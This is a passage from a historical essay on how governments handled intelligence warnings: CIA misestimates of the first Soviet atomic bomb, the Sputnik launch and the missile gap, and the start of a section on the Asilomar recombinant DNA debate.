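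The German invasion gave Moscow a stronger excuse for delay than London had. Having lost much of its territory, the Soviet Union could hardly have built separation plants in 1942. It was also reasonable to suspect the reports, since rival services do plant false documents. Holloway notes in *Stalin and Intelligence* that the reports reaching Stalin before the German attack of June 1941 did not all agree. These excuses are much weaker for 1944 and early 1945, when the Red Army was winning and Kurchatov's physicists had had well over a year to test what the spies sent. By then Moscow had the intelligence it needed, and the delay was due to policy inaction. The delay did not harm the Soviet war effort against Germany, since no Soviet bomb could have been ready in time, but it prolonged the American monopoly, which lasted until August 1949.

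Fear of a German bomb had started this work, but Germany never built one. German physicists worked on fission, but their government never settled on a coherent strategy for it, and Gosling judges that Germany was little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning. Secrecy may have helped a little. At Szilard's urging, the Columbia group withheld its measurement showing that graphite absorbed few neutrons, while a measurement by the German physicist Walther Bothe led his colleagues to abandon graphite. MIRI thinks that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may have mattered little because the project was so far behind for other reasons.

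Einstein was right about the technology but wrong, or at least much too worried, about Germany. Roosevelt still had good reason to act, because fission had been discovered in a Berlin laboratory and Germany had set aside much of a leading institute to study uranium. If a probable loss is weighed against the cost of acting, even a modest chance that Hitler would get the bomb first justified spending far more than $6,000. It is harder to defend how long the Allies took to check their fear. They did not establish how little the Germans had done until ALSOS, a scientific intelligence mission, investigated in 1944, more than two years after Roosevelt had approved the full programme.

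## The first Soviet atomic test, 1949

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 at Semipalatinsk, in north-eastern Kazakhstan. The bombing of Hiroshima had already shown that such a weapon worked, and most American officials expected Moscow to build one eventually. Yet until the week of the test, the CIA thought a Soviet bomb would most probably come in 1953, even though its own officers were closely tracking shipments of an important material for Soviet reactor fuel.

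### The estimates

Early predictions of a Soviet bomb varied widely. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, predicted that the Soviets would need 20 years, and President Truman thought they would never match the American achievement. The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates, which combined other agencies' work into national judgements, expected a bomb much sooner. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the office's forecasts from October 1946, when one paragraph in a survey of Soviet weapons predicted a bomb between 1950 and 1953. The drafters warned that such projections were "at best educated guesswork".

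By December 1947 the office considered it "doubtful" that the Soviets could have a bomb before 1953. In July 1948 the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, sent Truman a memorandum titled *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (Hillenkoetter, 1948). It put the earliest "remotely possible" date at mid-1950 and the most probable at mid-1953. Hillenkoetter told the president that the State Department, the Army, the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission had all agreed to the estimate. An interagency estimate in July 1949 reached the same conclusion.

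| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a bomb | Most probable date | Time left before the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 | 34 months |
| 1 June 1947 | January 1950 | None given | 27 months |
| 15 December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but doubtful before 1953 | 20 months |
| 6 July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 | 14 months |
| 13 July 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 | 47 days |
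| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 | 5 days |

None of these estimates allowed for a test in 1949. Steury writes that the projection last appeared on 24 August, but the CIA seems to have issued it once more. Burr (2009), a historian at the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, cites an intelligence memorandum of 20 September, three weeks after the test, that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. The CIA's History Staff printed the memorandum in 1994, so its date is well documented. Burr attributes the blunder to the office's distance from scientific intelligence. Secrecy may also have contributed, because very few people saw the report in which Hillenkoetter had by then told Truman about suspicious radioactivity over the Pacific.

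### Uranium and the American timetable

The analysts had hoped to follow Soviet progress through published papers, as physicists had followed one another's work before the war, but Soviet secrecy soon made that impossible. *Cold War Atomic Intel*, an article in the CIA's journal, describes how the Soviets built nuclear cities in dense forest and left them off maps. So the analysts turned to quantities they thought they could measure from outside, especially the supply of uranium.

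The United States and Britain had bought up most of the world's high-grade uranium ore, which could contain 50 per cent uranium or more, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 per cent. From April 1946 the Americans also restricted exports of equipment that a uranium industry would need. Western analysts estimated Soviet reserves from pre-war geological surveys and reasoned that a shortage of ore would cancel out any help the Soviets got from spies or German scientists. But a government willing to process enough rock can get the same metal from poor ore, and by 1946 the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals that the analysts had no direct evidence of.

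The analysts estimated the speed of the Soviet programme from that of the American one. In their report of June 1947, they assumed that the Soviets had at most a small experimental reactor like the one Fermi started in December 1942. The United States had taken 31 months to get from that reactor to its first test. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit".

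Steury considers the American timetable a poor guide, because the Soviets had the published Smyth Report, espionage, captured German specialists and the certainty that a bomb was possible. But its interval between first reactor and first test was nearly right. Kurchatov started his first experimental reactor in Moscow in December 1946, and the Soviet test followed 32 months later. The analysts' larger mistake was to date the start of this interval about six months too late and then add years for shortages of ore and equipment.

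CIA analysts also failed to follow their own reasoning when the evidence changed. In a July 1948 memorandum, Hillenkoetter told Truman that earlier estimates of Soviet uranium reserves had been too low. If a uranium shortage was holding the Soviets back, larger reserves should have meant an earlier bomb. The CIA instead kept 1953 as the most probable date for the first bomb and raised its estimate of how many the Soviets could have by 1955, to at most 20 if the first came in 1953 or 50 if it came in 1950. The memorandum also reported that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947, which would have made it easier to believe that the programme was slow.

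The CIA also did not know how the Soviets were making plutonium. Heavy water can do the same job in a reactor as graphite. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, the agency knew the Soviets could produce heavy water on a large scale, but not that they had chosen graphite because it was quicker.

### The Bitterfeld calcium

The best evidence against the uranium estimate came from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. Henry Lowenhaupt, one of the Americans who worked on the case, described it in two articles for the CIA's journal. One of them, *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, reports that in December 1946 an engineer from the works volunteered in Berlin that it had begun producing 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day. Lowenhaupt's section, which was moving from the Manhattan Project to the new intelligence agency, saw at once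 that the calcium might be for making uranium metal, which can fuel a reactor. Calcium strips the oxygen or fluorine from uranium compounds and leaves the metal. A German firm had made uranium this way during the war, and its chief specialist, Nikolaus Riehl, had since gone to the Soviet Union with his team.

By mid-January 1947 the Americans had learned that the Soviets wanted 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. Distilling removes impurities such as boron, which absorb neutrons and can stop a chain reaction even in trace amounts. During the war, Bitterfeld had made only about 5 tons of calcium a month, in a less pure form for radio tubes. American companies made just 3 to 5 tons a year, but that comparison slightly exaggerates how unusual the order was, because the United States normally used magnesium instead of calcium to make its uranium. To rule out an innocent explanation, the British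 surveyed every non-nuclear use of calcium they could find in Britain and continental Europe.

Lowenhaupt writes in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* that 30 tons of calcium was enough to make 60 tons of uranium metal. The chemistry supports this, since the two calcium atoms needed to remove the oxygen from one molecule of uranium dioxide weigh about a third as much as the uranium atom. Thirty tons could therefore yield almost 90 tons of metal if none went to waste, so his figure leaves a reasonable margin. The 30 tons was what the Soviets were planning, though, since 500 kilograms a day comes to only 15 tons of calcium a month, and even that would have made about 30 tons of uranium.

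Other reports supported this. Adolf Krebs, a German physicist whom the Soviets had flown in for a job interview, fled to the West and reported that Riehl was producing uranium in quantity at Elektrostal, a town near Moscow. British intelligence learned that uranium ore from Czechoslovakia was going there too. Later in 1947 a source with access to the Bitterfeld works' records supplied papers showing that three rail cars of calcium had left for Elektrostal on 26 July. An American laboratory confirmed that samples of the calcium were pure enough for making reactor fuel. Lowenhaupt judged that by 1948 the British and Americans knew as much about the technical side of the Bitterfeld operation as the Soviets did.

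In a June 1947 report, the analysts inferred from the calcium that the Soviets were apparently building two plutonium reactors with a combined power of 500 megawatts. They discounted this inference because they believed the Soviets had only 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserve, too little for a project of that size. They concluded that the Soviet programme was going badly. Lowenhaupt later called this "hubris", because nobody considered that the Soviets might know their own needs and that the Western estimate of their ore might be wrong.

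The ore figures did not rule out an early bomb. The 514 tons of oxide contained roughly 440 tons of uranium, and the reserves brought the total to about 2,640 tons. If the mines could keep up, this would have supplied a plant making 60 tons a month for some 44 months. A shortage after that would have limited the Soviet stockpile much more than it delayed the first bomb.

The analysts could not have dated the test from the calcium shipments, which gave no information about the steps that remained: running a reactor, extracting the plutonium and designing a bomb. But two independent lines of evidence on the uranium supply conflicted, which was a good reason to recheck the geology or at least widen the range of dates. The shipping papers and the samples arrived in the second half of 1947, but in December the CIA moved its forecast in the wrong direction, pushing the likely date later, towards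 1953.

### Why nobody corrected the estimate

Steury found that none of the roughly 80 estimates the Office of Reports and Estimates wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet atomic programme. Separate status reports did cover it, so this count slightly overstates the neglect. But from 1948 the office was preoccupied with the Berlin blockade and the chance of a communist election victory in Italy. It also argued consistently that the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack the West. Historians have since vindicated that judgement, but it may have made the date of a Soviet bomb seem less pressing.

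On 29 September 1949 Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained to Hillenkoetter of an "almost total failure" to estimate the Soviet programme. He blamed the reliance on pre-war geology. Steury takes him to mean that the agency had collected the evidence it needed but analysed it badly. Steury also suggests that the analysts, who were mostly scientists, were used to hard data and distrusted what spies brought in. So this Type A failure occurred at the interpretation stage. The analysts also gave no weight to Soviet espionage against the Manhattan Project. In July 1950, months after the arrest of the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs, the CIA still denied that espionage had helped the Soviet programme.

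In *The Nuclear Spies*, as Jackson summarises it in *Book Review Roundtable*, Vince Houghton blames the organisation, arguing that American nuclear intelligence succeeded against Germany because Groves controlled all of it, and that the effort against the Soviet Union lacked such central control. But Allied troops could enter German laboratories and seize the physicists, which nobody could do in the Urals. Lowenhaupt's section had also come from Groves's own organisation. Above all, five separate American bodies accepted the 1948 estimate, and British intelligence, which reasoned from the same supposed shortage of ore, forecast a bomb by January 1951, which was closer but still well over a year late. A better organisation would have put the calcium reports in front of more people, but most of them shared the mistaken belief about ore.

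### How the Americans detected the test

The United States learned of the test because some officials had started preparing to detect one years earlier than the estimates implied was necessary. In September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, then the army chief of staff, made the air force responsible for detecting foreign nuclear explosions. According to Lowenhaupt, early intelligence on German scientists in the Soviet Union encouraged the air force to start this monitoring. An interim network was running routinely by the spring of 1949, only months before the test.

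On 3 September a weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska with filters that could trap debris from a nuclear explosion, and technicians found radioactivity on them. This was the detection network's 112th alert. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111, so anyone judging by past alerts would have expected another false alarm. Truman received his first report, *Report of Surveillance* (Hillenkoetter, 1949), on 9 September. It listed an atomic explosion in Asia first among the possible causes, but also included a volcano, gases from an American plutonium plant and an accident at a Soviet one. A volcano in northern Japan had erupted the day before the flight.

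Further checks ruled out the alternatives. The air force collected more samples, and a private laboratory and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory analysed them separately. Los Alamos found fission products that were probably no more than a month old. The navy found more evidence in rainwater, and the British, at American request, flew sorties to sample the radioactive air as it passed north of Scotland. Weather analysts traced the air back to an explosion between 27 and 29 August, and the debris showed that the bomb had used plutonium. A panel that included Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer endorsed the result. *How the U.S. Found Out About Russia's First Nuclear Test* (Lynch, 2019) reports that Truman had confirmation on 21 September, 23 days after the explosion. The checks took less than two weeks after his first report, and the United States had little to lose by waiting that long.

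Truman announced the test on 23 September, explaining in *Atomic Explosion Occurs in the U.S.S.R* (Truman, 1949) that Americans were entitled to know about atomic developments as far as national security allowed. He also wanted to do so before the Soviets could boast about the test, according to *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* (Burr, 2019). Stalin had wanted to keep the test secret so as not to spur the American programme. Once the test was known, it did spur the programme, and Truman expanded the nuclear arsenal and pushed ahead towards a hydrogen bomb (EBSCO, 2019). In April 1950 a government report known as NSC 68 called for a massive increase in military spending, partly because of the Soviet bomb. The government responded within months, but it had lost the years of preparation it had expected from the intelligence estimates.

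In October 1949 Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that the CIA had been wrong by only "a few months" and that he did not think it had been taken by surprise. He was counting from mid-1950, the earliest date the CIA had thought possible, about 10 months after the test. Counted from mid-1953, the date the CIA had thought most probable, the error was about 46 months. The committee's chairman, Senator Brian McMahon, read out the mid-1953 estimate, and a colleague called it a "very bad mis-estimate".

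American intelligence soon went from underestimating Soviet capabilities to overestimating them. That same month, the air force judged that the Soviets could already deliver atomic bombs to the north-western United States. Burr notes that the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable bombs even at the end of 1951. American estimates of Soviet missiles later in the 1950s were also too high.

### How typical the error was

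Researchers who have counted such errors disagree about whether overestimates or underestimates are more common. Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount's *Misunderestimation* (2006) examined American intelligence on 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. It found that the United States overestimated their progress much more often than it underestimated it or got it right, which would make the 1949 underestimate of Soviet progress unusual. Koch's *Weapons grade* reports that Montgomery counted nine overestimates among the 16, including Libya, North Korea and Iran.

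Montgomery and Mount attribute the overestimates mainly to the influence of existing policy. Montgomery's example was North Korea, where American warnings about a secret uranium-enrichment programme grew more ominous in the early 2000s as relations worsened. In 2010 he still thought those warnings dubious. That November, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a working enrichment plant. The case shows how risky it is to class a warning as a false alarm while the other side is still hiding the evidence, although the earlier warnings may have been wrong about the programme's scale or timing.

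Alex Bollfrass studied British, American and German archives and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He reports in Good Authority that American and British estimates were correct well over 90 per cent of the time, and that underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. He also found that agencies did worse on larger and more complex programmes, even when they had more information about them, which fits the Soviet case.

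The two counts are hard to reconcile. If the United States overestimated nine countries just once each, Bollfrass's ratio would imply 90 underestimates, and an error rate below 10 per cent would then require about 1,000 estimates. Some of the gap arises because the studies cover different periods, and the rest probably comes from different definitions of an error. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, which compares American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina, shows how much the definition matters. In 1965 British intelligence overstated how quickly India could build a bomb. In 1969 it thought India unlikely to start a weapons programme within five years and promised ministers six months' warning of an atmospheric test. India exploded a device underground in 1974, and British intelligence gave no such warning. A researcher could fairly classify this record as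 an overestimate of India's capability, an underestimate of its intentions, or both.

American intelligence underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the Gulf War of 1991 and overestimated it in 2002. Iraq misled international inspectors before the war, and inspectors who went in afterwards found large uranium-enrichment works that Western agencies had missed. In 2002 American intelligence judged that Iraq was rebuilding the programme, which it had in fact abandoned after the war. Iraq had kept its position unclear to deter Iran, and American analysts did not accept that inspections had worked. The earlier surprise probably made them more suspicious, since a government that had hidden one programme could be hiding another. Assuming that a secret programme was further along than the evidence showed would have improved the estimates of 1949 and 1990, but in 2002 the same assumption helped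 lead the United States into a war over weapons that did not exist.

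## Sputnik and the missile gap, 1954–1961

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American analysts had misjudged the date of the first Soviet atomic bomb by years, but they correctly predicted the year of this launch. President Eisenhower knew it was coming and had decided not to race the Soviets. The launch surprised the American public, and in the alarm that followed, officials, politicians and columnists warned that the Soviets would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. That warning was wrong, but it led to much more spending than the accurate satellite forecast had.

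### The warnings before Sputnik

In September 1954 Richard Bissell, an assistant to the director of the CIA, wrote in a memorandum to the agency's deputy director that either superpower could almost certainly orbit a small satellite within three years. He wanted the United States to do it first, for the prestige, and warned that a Soviet satellite would seriously threaten national security if Washington had not prepared for it. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) traces the record from this memorandum to the launch. The obvious occasion for a satellite was the International Geophysical Year, a programme of earth research by nearly 70 countries, planned for July 1957 to December 1958. Its organisers called for satellites at a meeting in Rome in October 1954, with Soviet scientists present. In April 1955 Bissell complained that the Pentagon's progress towards a decision was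 "little better than glacial".

The National Security Council, where the president meets his chief foreign and defence advisers, took up the subject in May 1955. Its policy paper, NSC 5520, is reproduced in the council's *Implications of the Soviet Earth Satellite for U.S. Security* (1957). NSC 5520 predicted that the first nation in orbit would gain considerable prestige, and warned that a Soviet success might weaken other countries' will to resist communism. In an attached letter, Nelson Rockefeller, a special assistant to Eisenhower, called the satellite effort "a race that we cannot afford to lose". Yet the paper did not make being first a goal. It proposed a small satellite by 1958, for about $20 million, provided that the work did not materially delay major defence programmes. The council approved it on 26 May. In late July the White House press secretary announced the satellite as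 the American contribution to the Geophysical Year, in *Statement by James C. Hagerty* (1955). The Soviets soon announced that they would launch satellites too.

In a joint estimate of December 1955, the American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviets could have a simple satellite by 1958. In January 1956 the CIA's science office wrote that an all-out effort could succeed in late 1956 or early 1957. In March 1957 the agencies concluded that the Soviets would probably make a major effort to be first and could launch that year. All these dates were estimates of when the Soviets would be able to launch, and a CIA review in 1958 conceded that the agency had never predicted a launch. The omission did little harm in this case, because the Soviets launched almost as soon as they could.

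The CIA did not know when the Soviets would launch their first satellite. In April 1957 it learned that they were preparing a launch, but could not tell whether it would be a missile test or a satellite. On 10 May its director, Allen Dulles, briefed Eisenhower on spy-plane evidence of activity at a second Soviet launch site, Tyuratam. According to the CIA's introduction to its released Sputnik documents, its science office reported in June that a launch was imminent. The documents that Ryan and Keeley quote are more cautious. The office hedged in its June article, and on 5 July Dulles told the deputy secretary of defense, Donald Quarles, that the evidence did not yet support even a statement of probability. On 17 July the CIA reported a Soviet scientist's remark that the launch would come in September or October. On 30 September it reported another Soviet scientist's claim that the satellite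 was still being tested. The Soviets launched it four days later.

Eisenhower therefore had good strategic warning but no tactical warning. Eloise Page, who worked in the CIA unit that collected scientific intelligence, claimed years later that the agency could have given him both. She recalled knowing by May 1957 that the launch would fall between 20 September and 4 October. She said Colonel Jack White, the head of the science office's missile division, would not circulate this because he distrusted anything the Soviets announced. Ryan and Keeley found no report from before July that named those months, so she may have misremembered when the information arrived. But if White did block it, the CIA's otherwise good warning record included a failure of communication.

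Ryan was a CIA analyst and Keeley a member of its History Staff, according to Code and Dagger's *CIA to Release New Sputnik Documents* (2017), and their article appeared in the CIA's own journal, so its conclusion that there was no intelligence failure warrants some caution. It is still convincing on the main point, because National Security Council records independently show that officials expected a Soviet satellite. The article also includes evidence unfavorable to the agency. A post-launch review found that the March 1957 estimate was based more on educated guesses than on hard facts, and Herbert Scoville, who had headed the science office, later called it a case where "we guessed right, but still did not succeed."

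### The choice of a slower rocket

In the summer of 1955 a committee of scientists had to choose between two main proposals for launching a satellite. The Army's Project Orbiter would use the existing Redstone missile, built under Wernher von Braun, who had led development of Germany's V-2. The Navy's Vanguard would carry better instruments, but two of its stages were still under development. Vanguard could not be ready before 1958, a year later than the Army's rocket.

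The committee was still divided after days of discussion in July, according to NASA's *Selecting a Satellite Plan*. Popular Science's *The Interservice Rivalry that Delayed America's First Satellite Launch* reports that on 3 August three members chose Vanguard, two chose Orbiter, two others who knew little about missiles sided with the majority, and one was absent. Time's *Reach for the Stars* quotes von Braun's protest that this was "not a design contest" but a contest to reach orbit. The Army would have won such a contest, but nobody had told the committee to put speed first.

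Eisenhower adopted the policy behind this choice partly to protect the missile programmes, which needed the same engineers and facilities. Roger Launius, a NASA historian quoted by SpaceNews, thinks a deciding factor was the president's spoken instruction not to interfere with work on intercontinental missiles or reconnaissance satellites. Eisenhower also wanted the satellite to serve science openly, which was easier with a rocket that had never been a weapon and whose design the government could discuss with foreign scientists.

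His third reason was free passage through space. No country had yet established that it could fly a satellite over another without permission, and the United States hoped to photograph Soviet territory from orbit. If a harmless scientific satellite crossed many borders and nobody objected, reconnaissance satellites could follow. NSC 5520 directed officials to avoid any action implying that satellites needed the consent of the countries below. Historians still disagree about how much this mattered in 1955.

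The Soviets then established the principle that satellites could pass over other countries. On 10 October 1957, six days after the launch, Quarles told the National Security Council (1957) that Sputnik had passed over practically every nation without protest, and that the Soviets had been "very helpful" in this respect. Being second may have served Eisenhower's purpose, since Moscow could hardly object to American satellites after that.

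The scientific reason was weaker, and Eisenhower had undermined it that spring. By May 1957 the expected cost had risen from $15–20 million to $110 million, partly because the scientists kept adding instruments. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 322d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) records his annoyance that they were "gold-plating" the satellite before anyone had shown that one could orbit at all. He told the council that national prestige depended on reaching orbit, not on the instruments, which was also von Braun's argument for the Army rocket. The members mostly discussed who would pay, and the defense secretary, Charles Wilson, remarked that the programme had "too many promoters and no bankers". The published minutes record no proposal to use the Army rocket.

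The Army soon showed that its satellite would have been only a small diversion. The Pentagon told it to go ahead on 8 November 1957, and 84 days later, on 31 January 1958, its team put the first American satellite, Explorer 1, into orbit. Vanguard followed on 17 March. If Eisenhower had given the order on 17 July 1957, when the CIA reported that the Soviet launch would come in September or October, a team working at the same speed would have been ready around 9 October, five days after Sputnik. To launch first, he would have had to act on the vaguer estimates of 1955 and 1956.

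Eisenhower's decision was therefore not simply policy inaction. He started a satellite programme in response to the early advice, then considered the argument for speed and rejected it for security reasons that were mostly sound. But he underestimated the political damage of coming second. At his news conference on 9 October, he acknowledged that people had told him more than once about the great psychological advantage of being first, but said that it "didn't seem to be a reason" to grow hysterical (Eisenhower, 1957, *The President's News Conference*). He could have kept the Army's project as a reserve at little expense. More intelligence would probably not have persuaded him to do so, as Ryan and Keeley also think, because he already had the warning and did not believe that prestige was worth much.

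### Why the public was surprised

The Soviets announced their satellite programme in 1955, and in the summer of 1957 one of their scientists told the Soviet press that the launch would come "in the next few months". Americans could have read this, but they did not know that their own government believed it. Its intelligence estimates were secret, and officials publicly described the American satellite as a contribution to science rather than as an entry in a race.

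Most of Congress knew no more than the public. In 1956 and 1957 the CIA gave the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy five briefings on Soviet missiles and the Senate Armed Services Committee three, but the records mention no estimate of when a satellite might fly. The agency did tell a few senior members privately, as one of them, Senator Richard Russell, confirmed after the launch. Representative William Minshall of Ohio, who almost certainly was not among them, accused the CIA of being "asleep at the switch". He was wrong, but his conclusion was reasonable given what he had been allowed to know.

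Eisenhower did little to correct the impression that Sputnik had taken his government by surprise. When a reporter asked on 9 October 1957 whether he had known that a launch was imminent, he replied "Not imminent", and said he was not sure anyone had ever officially told him about the Soviet work. Dulles had discussed the Soviet programme in front of him five months earlier. Eisenhower also said that the satellite itself did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". Photographs from the U-2 spy plane gave him good grounds for calm, since they indicated that the Soviets were not far ahead in missiles, but he could not cite them without revealing the flights. In November Dulles advised him to disclose that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites. Eisenhower refused, so he could not use his best evidence when people began to claim that the Soviets had pulled far ahead.

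### What Washington did after the launch

According to NASA's *Dwight D Eisenhower and a Nose Cone*, the uproar took several days to build. Eisenhower at first held to his plan. At the council's meeting on 10 October, Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences, warned against drawing the whole scientific community into a race with the Russians. Arthur Larson, head of the government's overseas information agency, hesitantly suggested trying to win the next great contest, perhaps by putting a man in orbit or reaching the moon. Eisenhower replied that the United States could not try to outdo the Russians in every branch of research, and told his officials to answer questions by saying they had a good plan and would stick to it.

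The plan was in trouble within two months. In council minutes of 5 December, published by NASA, a participant said that a publicised delay to the first attempt to launch a Vanguard satellite had made the country a "laughing-stock". The rocket exploded on its launch pad the next day. By then the Pentagon had brought in the Army. The Office of the Historian's *Briefing Note for May 13 NSC Meeting* records that Eisenhower gave certain missile and space programmes the highest national priority on 22 January 1958. That month, according to the Office of the Historian's *Record of Legislative Leadership Meeting*, the Republican senator William Knowland wanted an American satellite up soon to keep demands on the budget from "going hog wild".

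Congress and the administration also created new institutions. The Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency in February 1958 to run its most speculative work. Competition with the Soviets in high technology led Congress to pass two laws in 1958, according to the introduction to the National Archives' *Memorandum of Conference with President Eisenhower on October 8, 1957* (1957). The National Aeronautics and Space Act created NASA, and the National Defense Education Act paid for student loans and the teaching of science, mathematics and languages. These measures addressed the damage Sputnik had done to confidence in American science, while the military response depended on a much less certain inference.

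### The missile gap

A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead to another continent, and the Soviets had announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile in August 1957. But Sputnik did not show how accurate their missiles were, as Eisenhower pointed out to reporters, or how many they would build. On 10 October, Dulles mentioned that American intelligence had seen fewer Soviet heavy bombers than it expected. This might have been a sign that the agencies tended to overestimate Soviet forces, but Dulles raised the possibility that the Soviets were giving up bombers for missiles, as their leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was boasting.

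The most influential warning came from a committee led by H. Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who had helped to found the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute. Eisenhower had asked the committee in the spring of 1957 to study fallout shelters, but it widened its study to all of American defence. In its secret report of 7 November, the committee warned that by 1959 the Soviets might be able to launch a missile attack to which American bombers would be almost completely vulnerable. It proposed raising the planned number of American intercontinental missiles from 80 to 600 and spending about $44 billion extra over five years, some $25 billion of it on shelters. The increase would have averaged nearly $9 billion a year, when Eisenhower was asking Congress for $38 billion in new defence money. He rejected the shelters and most of the other proposals. In December the *Washington Post* printed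 the gist of the report, which gave his critics an official-sounding source for their fears.

The intelligence agencies supplied the numbers. The table gives the Soviet intercontinental missile force they expected in successive national estimates, all since declassified.

| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | 100 about a year after the first entered service, 500 after two or three years |
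| August 1958 | 100 in 1960, 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |

Estimates outside government were even higher. In 1958 the columnist Joseph Alsop predicted that by 1961 the Soviets would have 1,000 intercontinental missiles and the United States 70. In September 1961 the United States was ahead, with several dozen missiles, while the Soviets probably had about four launchers in regular service.

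The analysts' mistake was to infer what Soviet leaders would order from what Soviet factories could produce. The same inference had happened to work for Sputnik. But the R-7, the rocket that launched Sputnik, was a poor weapon because it was enormous, took hours to fuel and stood on an exposed pad that an enemy could easily destroy. The Soviet leadership built only a few and waited for a better design, while Khrushchev claimed that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. U-2 flights over the Soviet Union could have exposed the bluff sooner if they had covered more of the country, but Eisenhower limited them for fear of provoking Moscow and ended them after the Soviets shot down a U-2 in May 1960. Until then, when a flight found no missile bases, analysts could not tell whether there were none or the plane had not yet flown over them.

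Reconnaissance satellites settled the question of whether there was a missile gap. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 374th NSC Meeting*, officials told the council in 1958 that such satellites would depend on freedom of outer space, and hoped to have the first in service by March 1960. The first successful one returned its film in August 1960, and over the following year satellites photographed most of the places where the Soviets could have put missile bases. Eisenhower had cared more about free passage in space than about being first to orbit. That free passage helped to correct the mistaken belief in a missile gap, which the Soviets had encouraged by reaching orbit first.

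Washington had already made many of its decisions by the time the estimate fell. The main American missile programmes, including the intercontinental Atlas and Titan and the shorter-range Thor and Jupiter, were under way before Sputnik, so not all of these decisions came from the alarm. After the launch, Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, told him that missile work was going faster than anyone had foreseen in 1953 and 1954 (Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*). But the alarm made the government buy more of these weapons, and sooner. In December 1957 the United States offered its European allies Thors and Jupiters, which it later based in Britain, Italy and Turkey. Like the R-7, they stood in the open and took time to fuel, so they were likely to be destroyed in a first strike. Kennedy secretly agreed to remove the ones in Turkey to end the Cuban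 missile crisis of 1962.

Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 campaign. In February 1961 his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters privately that he saw no gap, and the White House disowned the remark when it became public. The following month Kennedy asked Congress for ten more submarines carrying Polaris missiles and for twice the production capacity for Minuteman, a solid-fuelled missile that could be kept ready in an underground silo. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen.

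Some of this was a sensible precaution. In 1957 nobody could rule out a large Soviet missile force, and the bombers were vulnerable on their crowded airfields. Dispersing them and keeping more of them ready to take off was relatively cheap, useful against other kinds of attack and easy to reverse. Missiles that could survive a first strike were also worth having whatever the Soviets built. The number of missiles is much harder to defend, since it kept growing after the evidence for a gap had collapsed. A large force takes years to plan and build, and by the time better intelligence arrives, contractors, military commands and members of Congress want the program to continue.

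The council's paper of May 1955 led to a programme that had put nothing into orbit 28 months later. Within 110 days of Sputnik, the United States had given missiles and space the highest priority, and within 119 days it had a satellite in orbit. The public shock overcame delays that had persisted despite accurate private warnings, but the government learned almost nothing from it about how many missiles the Soviets would build. Much of the faster spending went on catching up with a Soviet force that was estimated at several hundred missiles but turned out to have about four.

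## Genetic engineering: the Asilomar conference and the secret Soviet weapons programme, 1973–1992

In 1973 American biologists warned that a new method of combining genes might be dangerous, and three years later the agency that funded most of their research issued rules for using the method. By then the Soviet Union was applying the same science to biological weapons, in breach of a treaty it had helped to write. Western governments did not grasp the size of the Soviet programme until one of its institute directors defected in 1989. They then pressed Moscow about it in private for more than two years.

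### A warning from the inventors

Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from two organisms and joining the pieces. If they put the joined DNA into a bacterium, the bacterium copies it each time it divides, so they can grow as much as they need.

In June 1973 biologists at a Gordon Research Conference, one of a series of small scientific meetings, realised that such experiments had become practical. A majority voted to warn the presidents of the National Academy of Sciences and its Institute of Medicine that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public. Maxine Singer of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Dieter Söll of Yale, who chaired the conference, wrote the letter and asked for a study committee. *Science* printed it that September, two months before Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues published the experiment that had prompted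 the concern. One scientist objected to the letter's tone because nobody could yet know whether the work was hazardous.

The Academy gave the question to a committee led by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist. The committee met in April 1974. According to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, it recommended a temporary halt to the most dangerous experiments, an NIH committee to draft guidelines, and an international conference. It worried most about *E. coli*, the bacterium that most laboratories used. Strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease, so a harmful gene might spread from a laboratory to the public. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published the call for a pause in *Science* in July 1974. Its eleven signatories included Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA.

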